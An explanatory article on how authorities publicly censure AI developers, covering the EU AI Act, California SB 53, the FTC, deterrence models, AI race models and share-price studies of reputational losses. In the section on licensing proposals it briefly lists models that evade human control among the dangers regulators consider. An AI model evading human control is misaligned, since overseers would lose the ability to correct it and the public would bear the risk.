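# Public Censure and Reputational Sanctions Against AI Developers

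## What public censure is and who can issue it

On 16 January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a letter to xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of children and nonconsensual sexual images of adults. He announced the letter publicly, listed the state laws he thought the company was breaking, and gave it five days to show that it was acting.

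The letter is an example of public censure, an official public statement that a company has broken a rule or fallen short of a duty. It imposed no fine on xAI and did not itself restrict any product. Authorities have long used such statements against banks, factories and restaurants. They now also use them against AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, and especially against frontier developers, which work on the most capable models.

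Censure can hurt a company only if other people react to it. Customers may leave, recruits may turn down offers, investors may sell, and officials may become less friendly. The losses a company suffers when others learn of its conduct and treat it worse are called a reputational sanction. An authority that names a company usually hopes to deter both that company (specific deterrence) and others that hear of the case (general deterrence).

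### Three measures and their neighbours

In a warning letter, an authority describes a suspected breach, asks the company to correct it and usually sets a deadline. The authority has not yet proved anything and may keep the letter private. A published finding of noncompliance comes later, after the authority has investigated and normally heard the company's side. It names the company and the duty it breached, and gives the authority's reasons. A reprimand is a formal rebuke for an established breach, with no payment or restriction attached. It usually ends the case, whereas a finding may lead to a fine.

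Legally, an information request only seeks documents or answers and implies no conclusion about a breach, although refusing to answer can itself be a breach. News reports often present these requests as accusations. A fine takes money, while a binding order creates a duty to do something or stop doing it, and disobeying the order is a further offence. Bonta's letter took the form of a "cease and desist" demand, which reads like an order, but he would have had to go to court to get one.

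Real cases mix these measures. A decision to fine a company normally includes a finding that it broke the law, so when the authority publishes the decision, the company faces both the fine and the publicity. Measuring the effect of the publicity requires separating it from the effect of the fine.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the standard account of how mild and harsh measures fit together. Regulators and academics were then arguing over whether companies obey the law because of persuasion or punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that each side was right about some companies, and that a regulator cannot tell in advance which approach a particular company will respond to.

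In the enforcement pyramid, the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company does not comply. Above persuasion come warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, loss of the licence. The width of each layer represents the share of cases that should end there. The regulator moves back down once the company cooperates.

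Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because agencies have few inspectors and lawyers and persuasion takes less of their time. Punishing first also discourages cooperation. Many managers want to obey the law, or at least to think of themselves as law-abiding, and if an agency treats them as crooks from the start, they stop volunteering information and begin looking for loopholes.

Other companies comply only when it benefits them and will exploit an agency that can only talk, so persuasion depends on the threat of sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that the harsher the sanctions an agency holds in reserve, the more of its work it can do by persuasion. Intermediate sanctions matter too, because an agency that can only shut a company down will almost never dare to do so, and companies know that.

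A simple inequality captures the calculation of a company that counts only money. Let *c* be the cost of correcting the breach, *p* the probability that ignoring a letter brings a harsher sanction, *L* the loss from that sanction, and *R* the further loss if the public learns that the company ignored the letter. The company corrects the breach when

*c* < *R* + *pL*

*R* is close to zero for a private letter, so its effect depends on the threat of escalation. If an agency issues a public letter but can take no further action, *p* is zero and the letter's effect depends entirely on *R*.

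### Who can censure an AI developer now

The table lists the main powers in the European Union and the United States. The last column covers the publication of cases against named companies, not the documents that some of these laws require developers to publish about themselves.

| Authority | Power | What it can do | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101; in force for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Request information, evaluate models, require measures, issue preliminary findings, fine | Not mentioned in the fining rules |
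| National authorities in the EU | AI Act, Article 99 | Warnings, other non-monetary measures and fines, under national rules | Not mentioned in Article 99 |
| Data protection authorities in the EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 58 | Warnings, reprimands, orders, fines | Not mentioned for individual reprimands |
| California attorney general | SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Sue for a civil penalty | Not mentioned; the lawsuit is itself public |
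| New York attorney general | RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Sue for a civil penalty | Through the lawsuit, which is itself public |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act, sections 5 and 6 | Warning letters, complaints, settlements with binding orders | Allowed; required for proposed settlements |

The European powers are the newest. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing the Act's rules for those models in August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its powers already form a pyramid. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three that escalate in sequence: the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate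 a model directly, with access to source code if necessary, and then require the developer to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. Below these is an informal layer of talks, which lack the publicity of an open letter. The law firm WSGR reported in August 2026 that the AI Office has described these "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may use its formal powers if they do not settle its concerns.

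The European Commission's *Article 101* backs these measures with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the rules, withholding documents and refusing access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusals, but the article contains no such tier.) Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the documents on which the findings rely, except for business secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting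 time in court.

Neither Article 101 of the AI Act nor the procedural regulation has a clause on publishing the outcome. Article 101 provides only that information on fines goes to the board of national representatives "as appropriate". By contrast, Article 80 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the European Commission to publish its noncompliance and fining decisions, with the names of the parties. The AI Act's fining rules do not forbid publication, however, and they let the Commission set companies a deadline for marking the parts of a decision that they think contain business secrets, which makes most sense if outsiders are going to read the rest.

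For now, the Commission largely decides whether to name an AI developer under these rules. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened its first case under that act within months and published preliminary findings, and he writes that platforms took compliance more seriously after seeing this. He may be right, but he gives no data, and the same platforms also faced fines of up to 6 percent of turnover, so the effects of *R* and *pL* are hard to separate.

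National authorities will seldom be able to issue warnings to a frontier developer, even though Article 99 expressly lets member states include warnings among their penalties. When the same company supplies both the chatbot and the underlying model, the European Commission gives the AI Office enforcement of the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices. That leaves national authorities mainly with companies that build on someone else's model.

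Of these texts, only the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, explicitly provides for a reprimand. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can warn a company that its planned use of personal data is likely to break the law, and can reprimand the company if its use of the data has broken the law. Article 59 requires each authority to publish an annual report, which may list the types of infringement and measures taken. Whether an authority names the company in a particular case varies with national law and the authority's own practice.

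California's SB 53, by contrast, makes developers publish a good deal about themselves but keeps most of what the state learns confidential. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and a materially false statement about such risks is a violation. But reports of serious safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials anonymise their yearly summaries. The law gives officials no power to reprimand developers. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. Private citizens cannot sue over these duties, according to the National Law Review's *California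 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026); only employees protected as whistleblowers can bring their own claims.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on the attorney general to sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. State attorneys general can still write public letters under other laws, as Bonta did.

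The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has long sent warning letters as a matter of practice. Section 6(f) lets it publish information it gathers, except trade secrets, when publication is in the public interest. When it settles a case, its rules require it to put the proposed agreement on the public record for 30 days of comment. This is the clearest publication duty in the table, but it applies only near the end of a case.

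These differences affect how much of the pressure on developers must come from publicity. For a developer just above California's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the EU the ceiling is at least 3 percent, which Christoph estimates would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Unless California counts many violations at once, *pL* is small there, and any serious pressure would have to come from *R*. But the state withholds the incident reports from which the public might learn that something had gone wrong.

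### Naming in proposals to license frontier AI

Some proposals go further than any law in the table and would require a developer to get a government licence before releasing a frontier model, or even before training one. Naming plays a small part in these proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best known. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper discusses three ways to secure compliance with safety standards: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to punish, and licensing.

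The supervisory authority could "name and shame" developers, following the model of financial regulation. Supervisors in the US and the EU publish their sanctions for insider trading and market manipulation on their websites, with the nature of the breach and the identity of the offender. Anderljung and colleagues think that such announcements can deter "when combined with other regulatory tools", and they then turn to fines, exclusion from the market and loss of licence. They base this on the financial precedent and do not estimate how much publication alone adds. They also point out that any kind of enforcement, including censure, depends on information, so they would let the authority demand documents, inspect sites and require audits.

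The dangers the paper considers include models that help a non-expert make biological weapons and models that evade human control. Naming a company can look far too weak a response to these. It comes after the breach, and if one breach could kill a great many people, there may be no later chance for the company to behave better. On this view, the regulator needs to watch training runs and stop a noncompliant one while it is under way. The paper's example of a case bad enough to justify keeping a developer out of the market is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores repeated instructions from the regulator. This does little to ease the worry, because so much harm has already been done by then.

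Defenders of this approach reply that no regulator achieves perfect compliance, and that the aim is to have ordinary regulation in place before models become that dangerous. Naming is one of the regulator's tools, along with fines and licences, and leading developers may mind it more than outsiders assume. Licensing also answers part of the objection because it applies before release. But Anderljung and colleagues would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, because they worry about burdening developers whose models don't pose comparable risks.

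The reply is convincing for breaches that a company can repair, such as a late report or a missing safety framework, but not for the breach that causes the catastrophe, because the pyramid assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other again. A regulator can partly address this if it has the power to skip the lower layers, as the European Commission does under the EU rules. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding and before it opens proceedings.

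The bills now before the US Congress also rely mostly on the upper layers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime that requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The comparison does not cover public notices of a breach.

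Publicity would probably matter most under the *FRONTIER Act*, because it leaves developers the most freedom. The July version of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), since revised, would make large developers publish a safety framework, justify any material change to it within 30 days and hire an independent auditor every year. A summary of that version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month of noncompliance could cost thirty times California's maximum for a single violation. It also describes a public registry of the developers that have filed with the regulator. Anyone who checked the registry could see that a large developer was missing, although it would not list offenders.

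## Why bad publicity might change a company's conduct

For a published finding to change what an AI developer does, someone must discover a breach, an authority must publish it, and an audience must learn something new and treat the company worse. Managers must also foresee those losses and decide that the breach is not worth it. Most of the benefit has to come from this foresight, because an authority publishes a finding only after the breach has happened.

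### Where the chain can break

Companies control much of the evidence about their own conduct. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how open to be to audits and how much to spend on preventing harm. In the model, the vendor is exactly as open as its buyers require, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely.

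A company that expects a large loss of reputation may avoid steps that would bring its own misconduct to light, as Alexander and Arlen point out in *Does Conviction Matter?*, a draft paper on corporate crime in the US. Prosecutors can counter this with lighter penalties for companies that report themselves and cooperate. California keeps safety incident reports confidential, which gives up some publicity but may get the state more candid reports.

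People also have to learn something new from the publication. Alexander and Arlen ask whether a criminal conviction damages a company's reputation more than a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors do not seek a conviction as long as the company meets certain terms. They conclude that it should not, because both documents can contain the same facts about the crime, the company's controls and its reforms. Customers, suppliers and lenders react to evidence that dealing with the company has become riskier, whatever the legal label. The argument rests on an informal model, but it applies easily to reprimands. A regulator that censures a developer for chatbot answers already widely shared online reveals little about the answers. The censure may still reveal that managers knew about the problem, or that the regulator intends to go further.

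Even real news has to reach people who will believe it and act on it. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, built a model in which press coverage is the only check on developers. Safe products cost more to make. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay to follow a careful news outlet, or follow a free one whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss. Strategies that pay well spread. The payoffs imply that if every user followed the careful outlet, safety would pay when

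(2*a* − 1) × *v* > *k*

where *a* is the outlet's accuracy, *v* is what an adoption is worth to the developer, and *k* is the extra cost of safety. With 90 percent accuracy, safety pays if it costs less than 80 percent of the value of an adoption. With 60 percent accuracy the limit drops to 20 percent.

In one model's simulations, 39 percent of starting points led to a world where developers made no safe products and users adopted none at all. From the other starting points, behaviour moved in cycles. Good coverage made products safer, so users stopped paying for the coverage and adopted every product, and unsafe developers returned. One burst of publicity would therefore not be enough to keep products safe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes another problem in a related model, where regulators stop investing in their own checks when the press investigates developers well.

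Customers may believe a finding against their vendor and still be unable to switch easily. Someone who chats with an AI model can switch to another in minutes, but a company that has built its software around a model has to rebuild and retest that software. Burnat and Davidson show how this weakens the pressure on the vendor. In their worked example, harm has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor does enough to cut this to 37 percent. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27 percent, and adding independent audits reduces it to zero. The figures are illustrative, but the direction makes sense because customers who cannot leave gain little from monitoring the vendor, so they monitor less and the vendor spends less on safety.

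Criticism can also benefit a developer. A company that markets its chatbot as free from official interference may gain users when a regulator criticises it, and a government hostile to that regulator may take the company's side.

### When the losses outweigh the gain

The inequality in the previous section described a company that had already received a letter. A company deciding whether to break a rule in the first place faces a slightly different calculation. Let *p* now be the chance that the breach leads to a published finding. The company then loses *C* through customers, *S* through staff, *G* through government and *I* through investors. There is also a chance *q* that the authority escalates, at a cost *F* to the company. If the breach is worth *B*, a company that counts only money complies when

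*p* × (*C* + *S* + *G* + *I* + *q* × *F*) > *B*

The investor term, *I*, should include only the additional losses that investors cause, such as a higher cost of capital. A fall in the share price mostly reflects losses that investors expect the company to suffer through customers, staff and government, so including the whole fall would count those losses twice.

In an example with invented figures, a developer would gain $300 million by skipping a required set of tests. The chance of a published finding is 0.3, and the four reputational losses add up to $250 million. The expected loss from censure alone is 0.3 × $250 million, or $75 million, so the developer skips the tests. Suppose a published finding also has a 0.2 chance of leading to escalation, which would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected loss becomes 0.3 × ($250 million + $1 billion), or $375 million, so the developer runs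 the tests.

In this example, censure alone would not deter the developer even if a published finding were certain, because it would lose $250 million and gain $300 million. Escalation without any reputational loss has an expected cost of exactly $300 million, which only matches the gain, so bad publicity is what pushes the expected cost above the gain. With other figures, publicity could make no difference or be enough on its own.

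*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a condition of the same form to India's data protection law. In its example, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion, and the chance of both a breach and a sanction is 15 percent. The expected loss is therefore 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Even without the fine, the expected reputational loss would be 150 million, which still exceeds that cost. Publicity works better here because complying costs little relative to the reputational loss. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, which is plausible when fines are already large.

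The formula leaves out some practical factors. Managers may care more about their own jobs or reputations than about the company's money, and they may misjudge *p* badly. If censure serves as a badge of honour, *C* is negative. Publicity can also raise *q* if legislators or prosecutors take up a case because they read about it.

### Why it matters who is harmed

Economic theory predicts that a company will suffer much larger reputational losses when it harms people who deal with it, such as its customers, investors and staff (second-party harm), than when it harms people who have no dealings with it (third-party harm).

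The reasoning goes back to Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked when a company would keep a promise about quality if no court would enforce it. Their assumptions favour reputation: customers know who made the product, tell one another at no cost when a company cheats them, and never buy its high-quality goods again. Some companies would cheat even then. Under perfect competition, a company earns nothing beyond its costs, so it has no future profit to lose. A company stays honest only if

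*H* / *r* > *K* / (1 + *r*)

where *H* is the yearly profit from honest trade, *K* is the profit from one year of cheating, and *r* is the interest rate. At 5 percent, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the yearly honest profit. The assumptions are generous, though, and Klein and Leffler note that forgetful customers, or a stream of new ones who have not heard the news, make cheating more attractive.

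Under this theory, a frontier developer that expects large future profits has a great deal to lose. But the theory explains only why customers would leave a company they fear will cheat them, not why they would leave one that has harmed someone else.

The measured losses fit this pattern. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) studied the fall in companies' share values after news of fraud. Legal costs accounted for only 5.5 percent of that fall, according to the University of Washington. By contrast, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo) reports that earlier studies found small and insignificant losses where the victims were the public at large.

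Fines showed the reverse pattern. A book chapter, *The reputational penalty firms bear from committing criminal fraud* (1996), puts the median criminal fine for defrauding private parties at 14 percent of the loss in 1988. For pollution, the median was 371 percent. The chapter argues that heavier fines for private fraud could do more harm than good, because criminal penalties would replace deterrence that reputation already provides. Reputation provides little deterrence where the public bears the harm, so formal penalties have to provide more.

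This is a problem for censure of AI developers, because the gravest dangers fall mainly on the public. Suppose an authority finds that a developer skipped tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A bank that uses the model to write letters would have to spend money to switch to a rival, and switching would barely reduce its own risk from an epidemic. *C* may therefore stay small even if the bank's managers are alarmed.

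Customers and investors may react even when the danger falls on other people. A company that lied about its tests may lie about other things, and they may conclude that its weak controls threaten them too. Alexander and Arlen note that a crime can expose poor governance. An authority that wants customers to react should therefore publish evidence of deception or bad management as well as describe the danger to the public. Staff may also leave for reasons of conscience, and officials are supposed to care about third parties, so *S* and *G* may matter more than *C* for public dangers.

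Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a good safety record to help AI companies attract talent and customers. But the rewards they describe mostly go to safety work with visible results. Training on human ratings improves a company's reputation because it stops chatbots from insulting users. Methods for supervising models whose work humans can't easily judge bring less reputational benefit because they are too early in development to help with current products. A developer that responds only to reputation may therefore put more effort into preventing embarrassing failures than catastrophic ones.

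### Shaming that lets the offender back in

Managers react to censure emotionally as well as strategically. *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (Braithwaite, 1989) argues that shaming can reduce offending or increase it, depending on its form. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act but treats the offender as a respected member of the community, and it ends with acceptance once the offender has made amends. Stigmatising shaming labels the offender a bad person and never withdraws the label. Offenders who are cast out in this way have less reason to care what the community thinks and may seek approval from others who reject its rules.

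For an AI developer, a reintegrative notice would describe the breach, credit what the company had already fixed and explain what would close the case. The authority would announce the closure as prominently as the breach. Alexander and Arlen reach a similar conclusion on economic grounds. When a company replaces the managers responsible, improves its controls or accepts an outside monitor, it becomes less risky to deal with, and its reputation can recover.

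The rival claim is that shaming breeds defiance. *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, argues that people may take pride in offending again if they think a punishment unfair, feel no bond with whoever imposes it and refuse to feel ashamed. Which claim holds depends largely on whether the company accepts the authority's right to judge it. A developer that regards a regulator as ignorant or politically motivated may treat even a courteous notice as an attack.

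Some evidence supports Braithwaite. He and Toni Makkai (1994) studied inspections of Australian nursing homes and found that compliance improved more after visits by inspectors who disapproved of breaches while showing respect than after visits by lenient or stigmatising ones. But those inspectors dealt face to face with small organisations, and a public notice to a large company is much less personal.

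Reintegration can also weaken deterrence. If a company can restore its standing quickly, it foresees smaller losses, and a planned breach looks more attractive. The authority can limit this effect by readmitting the company only after it makes repairs that require money or effort.

### Broken safety pledges in an AI race

So far *B* has been a fixed sum, but competition can greatly increase it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. In the paper's illustrative scenario, racing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period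 to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent.

On his figures, if the three developers start level, a one-month head start raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent. If the prize is worth $100 billion, another invented figure, skipping a month of safety tests is worth about $1.7 billion. That is more than four times the $375 million that was enough to deter the developer in the earlier example.

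In this model, developers would not keep a promise to slow down, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. A signatory that broke it would risk only bad publicity, unless it also broke a law.

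Sanctions for broken pledges do better in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race for a large prize, and each can follow safety precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them is cheaper and makes development *s* times as fast, but it brings a risk *d* of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Unsafe development wins out even though both developers would do better under safety when

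1 − 1/*s* < *d* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the dilemma arises when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, both do better by taking the risk, so punishing all unsafe development would hold back useful innovation.

Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to pledge to develop safely, and punish only those that break the pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, so one that refuses cannot count on its rival to develop safely. This arrangement reduces unsafe development in the dilemma range without penalising developers that openly take risks below that range. The results are similar whether the rival or an outside institution does the punishing.

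When punishing a rival also harms the punisher, some developers that cheat survive. They promise to work safely so that their rival will show restraint, then cut corners. Han and colleagues suggest attacking such a developer's public reputation, but the punishment in their model slows its development instead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

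The case for leaving alone developers who take risks openly is weaker than it looks, because the payoffs include only the developers' gains and losses. A risk that seems acceptable to two competitors may be terrible for everyone else. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, but they write it themselves and can make its promises vague enough to be hard to break.

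Rivals' reactions may matter as much as the size of the sanction. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race, with 338 participants in the main analysis. Safe choices moved a player forward one step and unsafe ones a step and a half, but unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so and when they were behind.

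The players were not companies, and they risked a setback rather than a punishment. But if developers react the same way, publishing a finding has a side effect that the deterrence condition leaves out. Rivals learn that a competitor has cut corners, and if that competitor then suffers no visible loss, they have a reason to do the same.

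## Share-price studies of publicised wrongdoing

Share prices offer one way to estimate reputational losses. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price should fall when investors learn of wrongdoing that they expect to reduce those profits. If the company's market value falls by more than any fine, the difference is a rough estimate of the reputational loss.

### How an event study works

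Prices also move for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing, and researchers use event studies to strip out as much of that movement as they can. They first measure how a company's shares normally move with the market, usually over about a year before the news. Then, for each day around the announcement, they calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the share's usual daily drift and β is the strength of its response to the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market rises by 0.5 percent on the day a regulator announces a fine. The company's shares should rise by 0.6 percent. If they fall by 2.4 percent instead, the abnormal return is −3 percent.

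Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, often starting the day before the announcement in case the news leaked, and average the totals across companies. To estimate the reputational part, they subtract what the company has to pay:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fine − compensation

If a company worth £10 billion loses 3 percent of its value, or £300 million, and has to pay a £20 million fine and £30 million in compensation, the remaining £250 million is its reputational loss.

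The method assumes that investors absorb the news within days and that nothing else important happens to the company in that time. It also measures only the effect of unexpected news. If investors already expect a finding, the price has already fallen, and it may rise on publication if the finding is milder than they feared. Besides reputational losses, the remainder includes profits the company will lose by giving up the forbidden practice and the cost of any further penalties investors expect.

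### British cases with a single announcement

In the US, news of wrongdoing usually comes out in stages, sometimes over several years. Investors may hear rumours, then learn of an investigation, then of charges, a penalty and private lawsuits. Each piece of news moves the share price a little, and researchers have to decide which movements to count.

Armour and colleagues avoided this problem by studying British cases from January 2001 to January 2011. In those years the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange announced a case only when they had finished it. The FSA first sent the company a private warning notice and considered its reply. The public saw only the final notice, which gave the facts and the payment. The FSA published one even when the company settled. Investors in the UK also had almost no way to bring class actions,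 so further lawsuits were unlikely. (British regulators later began announcing some investigations early, which led to a separate dispute.)

Of the 341 cases the regulators had announced, 83 were against listed companies. Armour and colleagues removed 28 of these because the news had come out early, seven because the notice did not give the amount of compensation, three because the company had changed owners, and five because other news about the company appeared within a day of the announcement. That left 40 cases, 29 of them involving financial companies.

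Over the three days around the announcement, these companies lost an average of 1.68 percent of their value. Shares fell by 2.62 percent on average in the 26 cases where the company had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products or telling the market important news too late. In the other 14 cases, where the company had harmed third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percent. The fall in the first group did not reverse over the next ten days.

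The averages below, as percentages of company value, show how the authors got from the price to the reputational loss.

| | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed (26) | Third parties harmed (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in value | 1.68 | 2.62 | 0.24 rise |
| Fine | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reputational loss | 1.41 | 2.31 | 0.43 gain |

The study's best-known result is that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. The rounded averages give 1.41 ÷ 0.15, or a little over nine. But the companies also paid compensation, and the reputational loss was only about five times the fine and compensation combined. The article's conclusion applies the figure of nine to that total, which does not match its averages.

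The size of the payment did not predict the size of the reputational loss. This suggests that investors were reacting to the facts in the notice, which is encouraging for censure without a fine. The evidence is indirect, though, because the regulators announced these findings together with a payment. Armour and colleagues also checked whether the losses simply reflected lost income from a forbidden practice. Breaches that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, brought no larger losses than breaches that did not, such as weak protection of customers' data.

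The estimates are less precise than "nine times" suggests. The test statistic for the average reputational loss implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 3.1 percent to a gain of about 0.3 percent. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, gives stronger support for a loss. With most of the excluded cases restored, for a total of 80, the average fall in value shrank to 0.92 percent, but the gap between the two groups remained.

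The third-party result rests on only 14 cases, so the data are still compatible with a reputational loss of more than 1.5 percent. Half of these cases were failures to report transactions properly, and investors may have ignored them because the breaches were dull rather than because the harm fell on third parties. A finding that an AI developer had skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would be much more alarming.

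### Pollution and the cost of legal penalties

Pollution is a better test because it can seriously harm third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but that the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, leaving little to count as a reputational loss.

The asset manager Mirova's summary, also called *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, describes a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by 1.69 percent on average when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58 percent when the authorities announced formal charges. Among the cases with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cleanup or compliance cost was $93.6 million. After the researchers excluded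 cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Share prices fell more where the eventual fine or damage award was larger, but the size of the fall did not depend on the type of harm. Investors seem to have treated the news mainly as a sign of how much the company would have to pay.

These data end before social media and before many investors began screening companies for their environmental record, so reputation might matter more now. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) tested this by repeating the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases. It confirmed the original result. In the newer cases, share prices fell less and the reputational losses were still insignificant. Average penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative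 to the companies' value.

The British and American results broadly fit the theory of third-party harm. A finding that an AI developer lied to business customers about how it handles their data resembles mis-selling, and could cost the developer far more than the fine. A finding that it exposed the public to danger resembles pollution, and investors may react only to the penalty they expect. If the authority cannot impose one, they may barely react. Armour and colleagues therefore call for much higher penalties when the victims are third parties.

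### Data protection fines and Facebook

Breaches of privacy law often harm a company's own users, so theory predicts a reputational loss. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues studied 25 announcements of GDPR fines, mostly against European companies, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (2021). Share values fell by about 1 percent on average up to three days after the news, and in almost every case the company lost far more market value than the amount of the fine.

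That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because shares often move by 1 percent on an ordinary day, and a 1 percent fall in a company worth €50 billion is a loss of €500 million, more than most privacy fines. The average across all 25 cases is therefore more informative than the gap in any one of them. Ford and colleagues also looked at four large fines that companies appealed. Shares rose when an appeal succeeded and fell when it failed, but neither movement was statistically significant.

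Orlando and Pulcini (2025), in *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms*, looked only at fines above €1 million. They found that companies differed widely. Some seemed exposed to reputational and regulatory risk, while others showed little reaction to the news. They also searched for the time windows in which prices were most sensitive. This is useful for exploring the data, but the more windows researchers try, the more likely they are to find a reaction by chance.

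The threat of penalties can also make other bad news more costly. According to the University of East Anglia, Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto studied 1,013 US companies, some of them exposed to the GDPR. After the law took effect, news of a data breach was associated with a fall of up to 5.3 percent in the shares of exposed companies, relative to unexposed ones. Motoki and Pinto think investors were anticipating fines and lawsuits. If so, much of the apparent reputational damage is *q* × *F*, the expected cost of escalation.

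Share prices can recover quickly after publicised wrongdoing. In March 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users, later estimated at up to 87 million. Facebook's shares fell by almost 7 percent on the next trading day but returned to their earlier level within about two months.

*The impact of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data scandal* (Jeleskovic and Wan, 2024) found positive abnormal returns across US technology companies in the three days after the news. Part of this may be an artefact of measuring returns against the NASDAQ 100. Facebook had a large weight in that index, so its fall lowered the benchmark and made other companies look better. The paper also found a delayed negative effect on some groups of companies after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress.

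In July 2019 the press reported that the FTC had approved a settlement of about $5 billion with Facebook over its handling of user data. The shares rose almost 2 percent that day. Facebook had already told investors in April to expect to pay $3 billion to $5 billion, so the report mostly removed uncertainty. An event study confined to that day would find no punishment, even though the company had to pay one of the largest penalties in the FTC's history.

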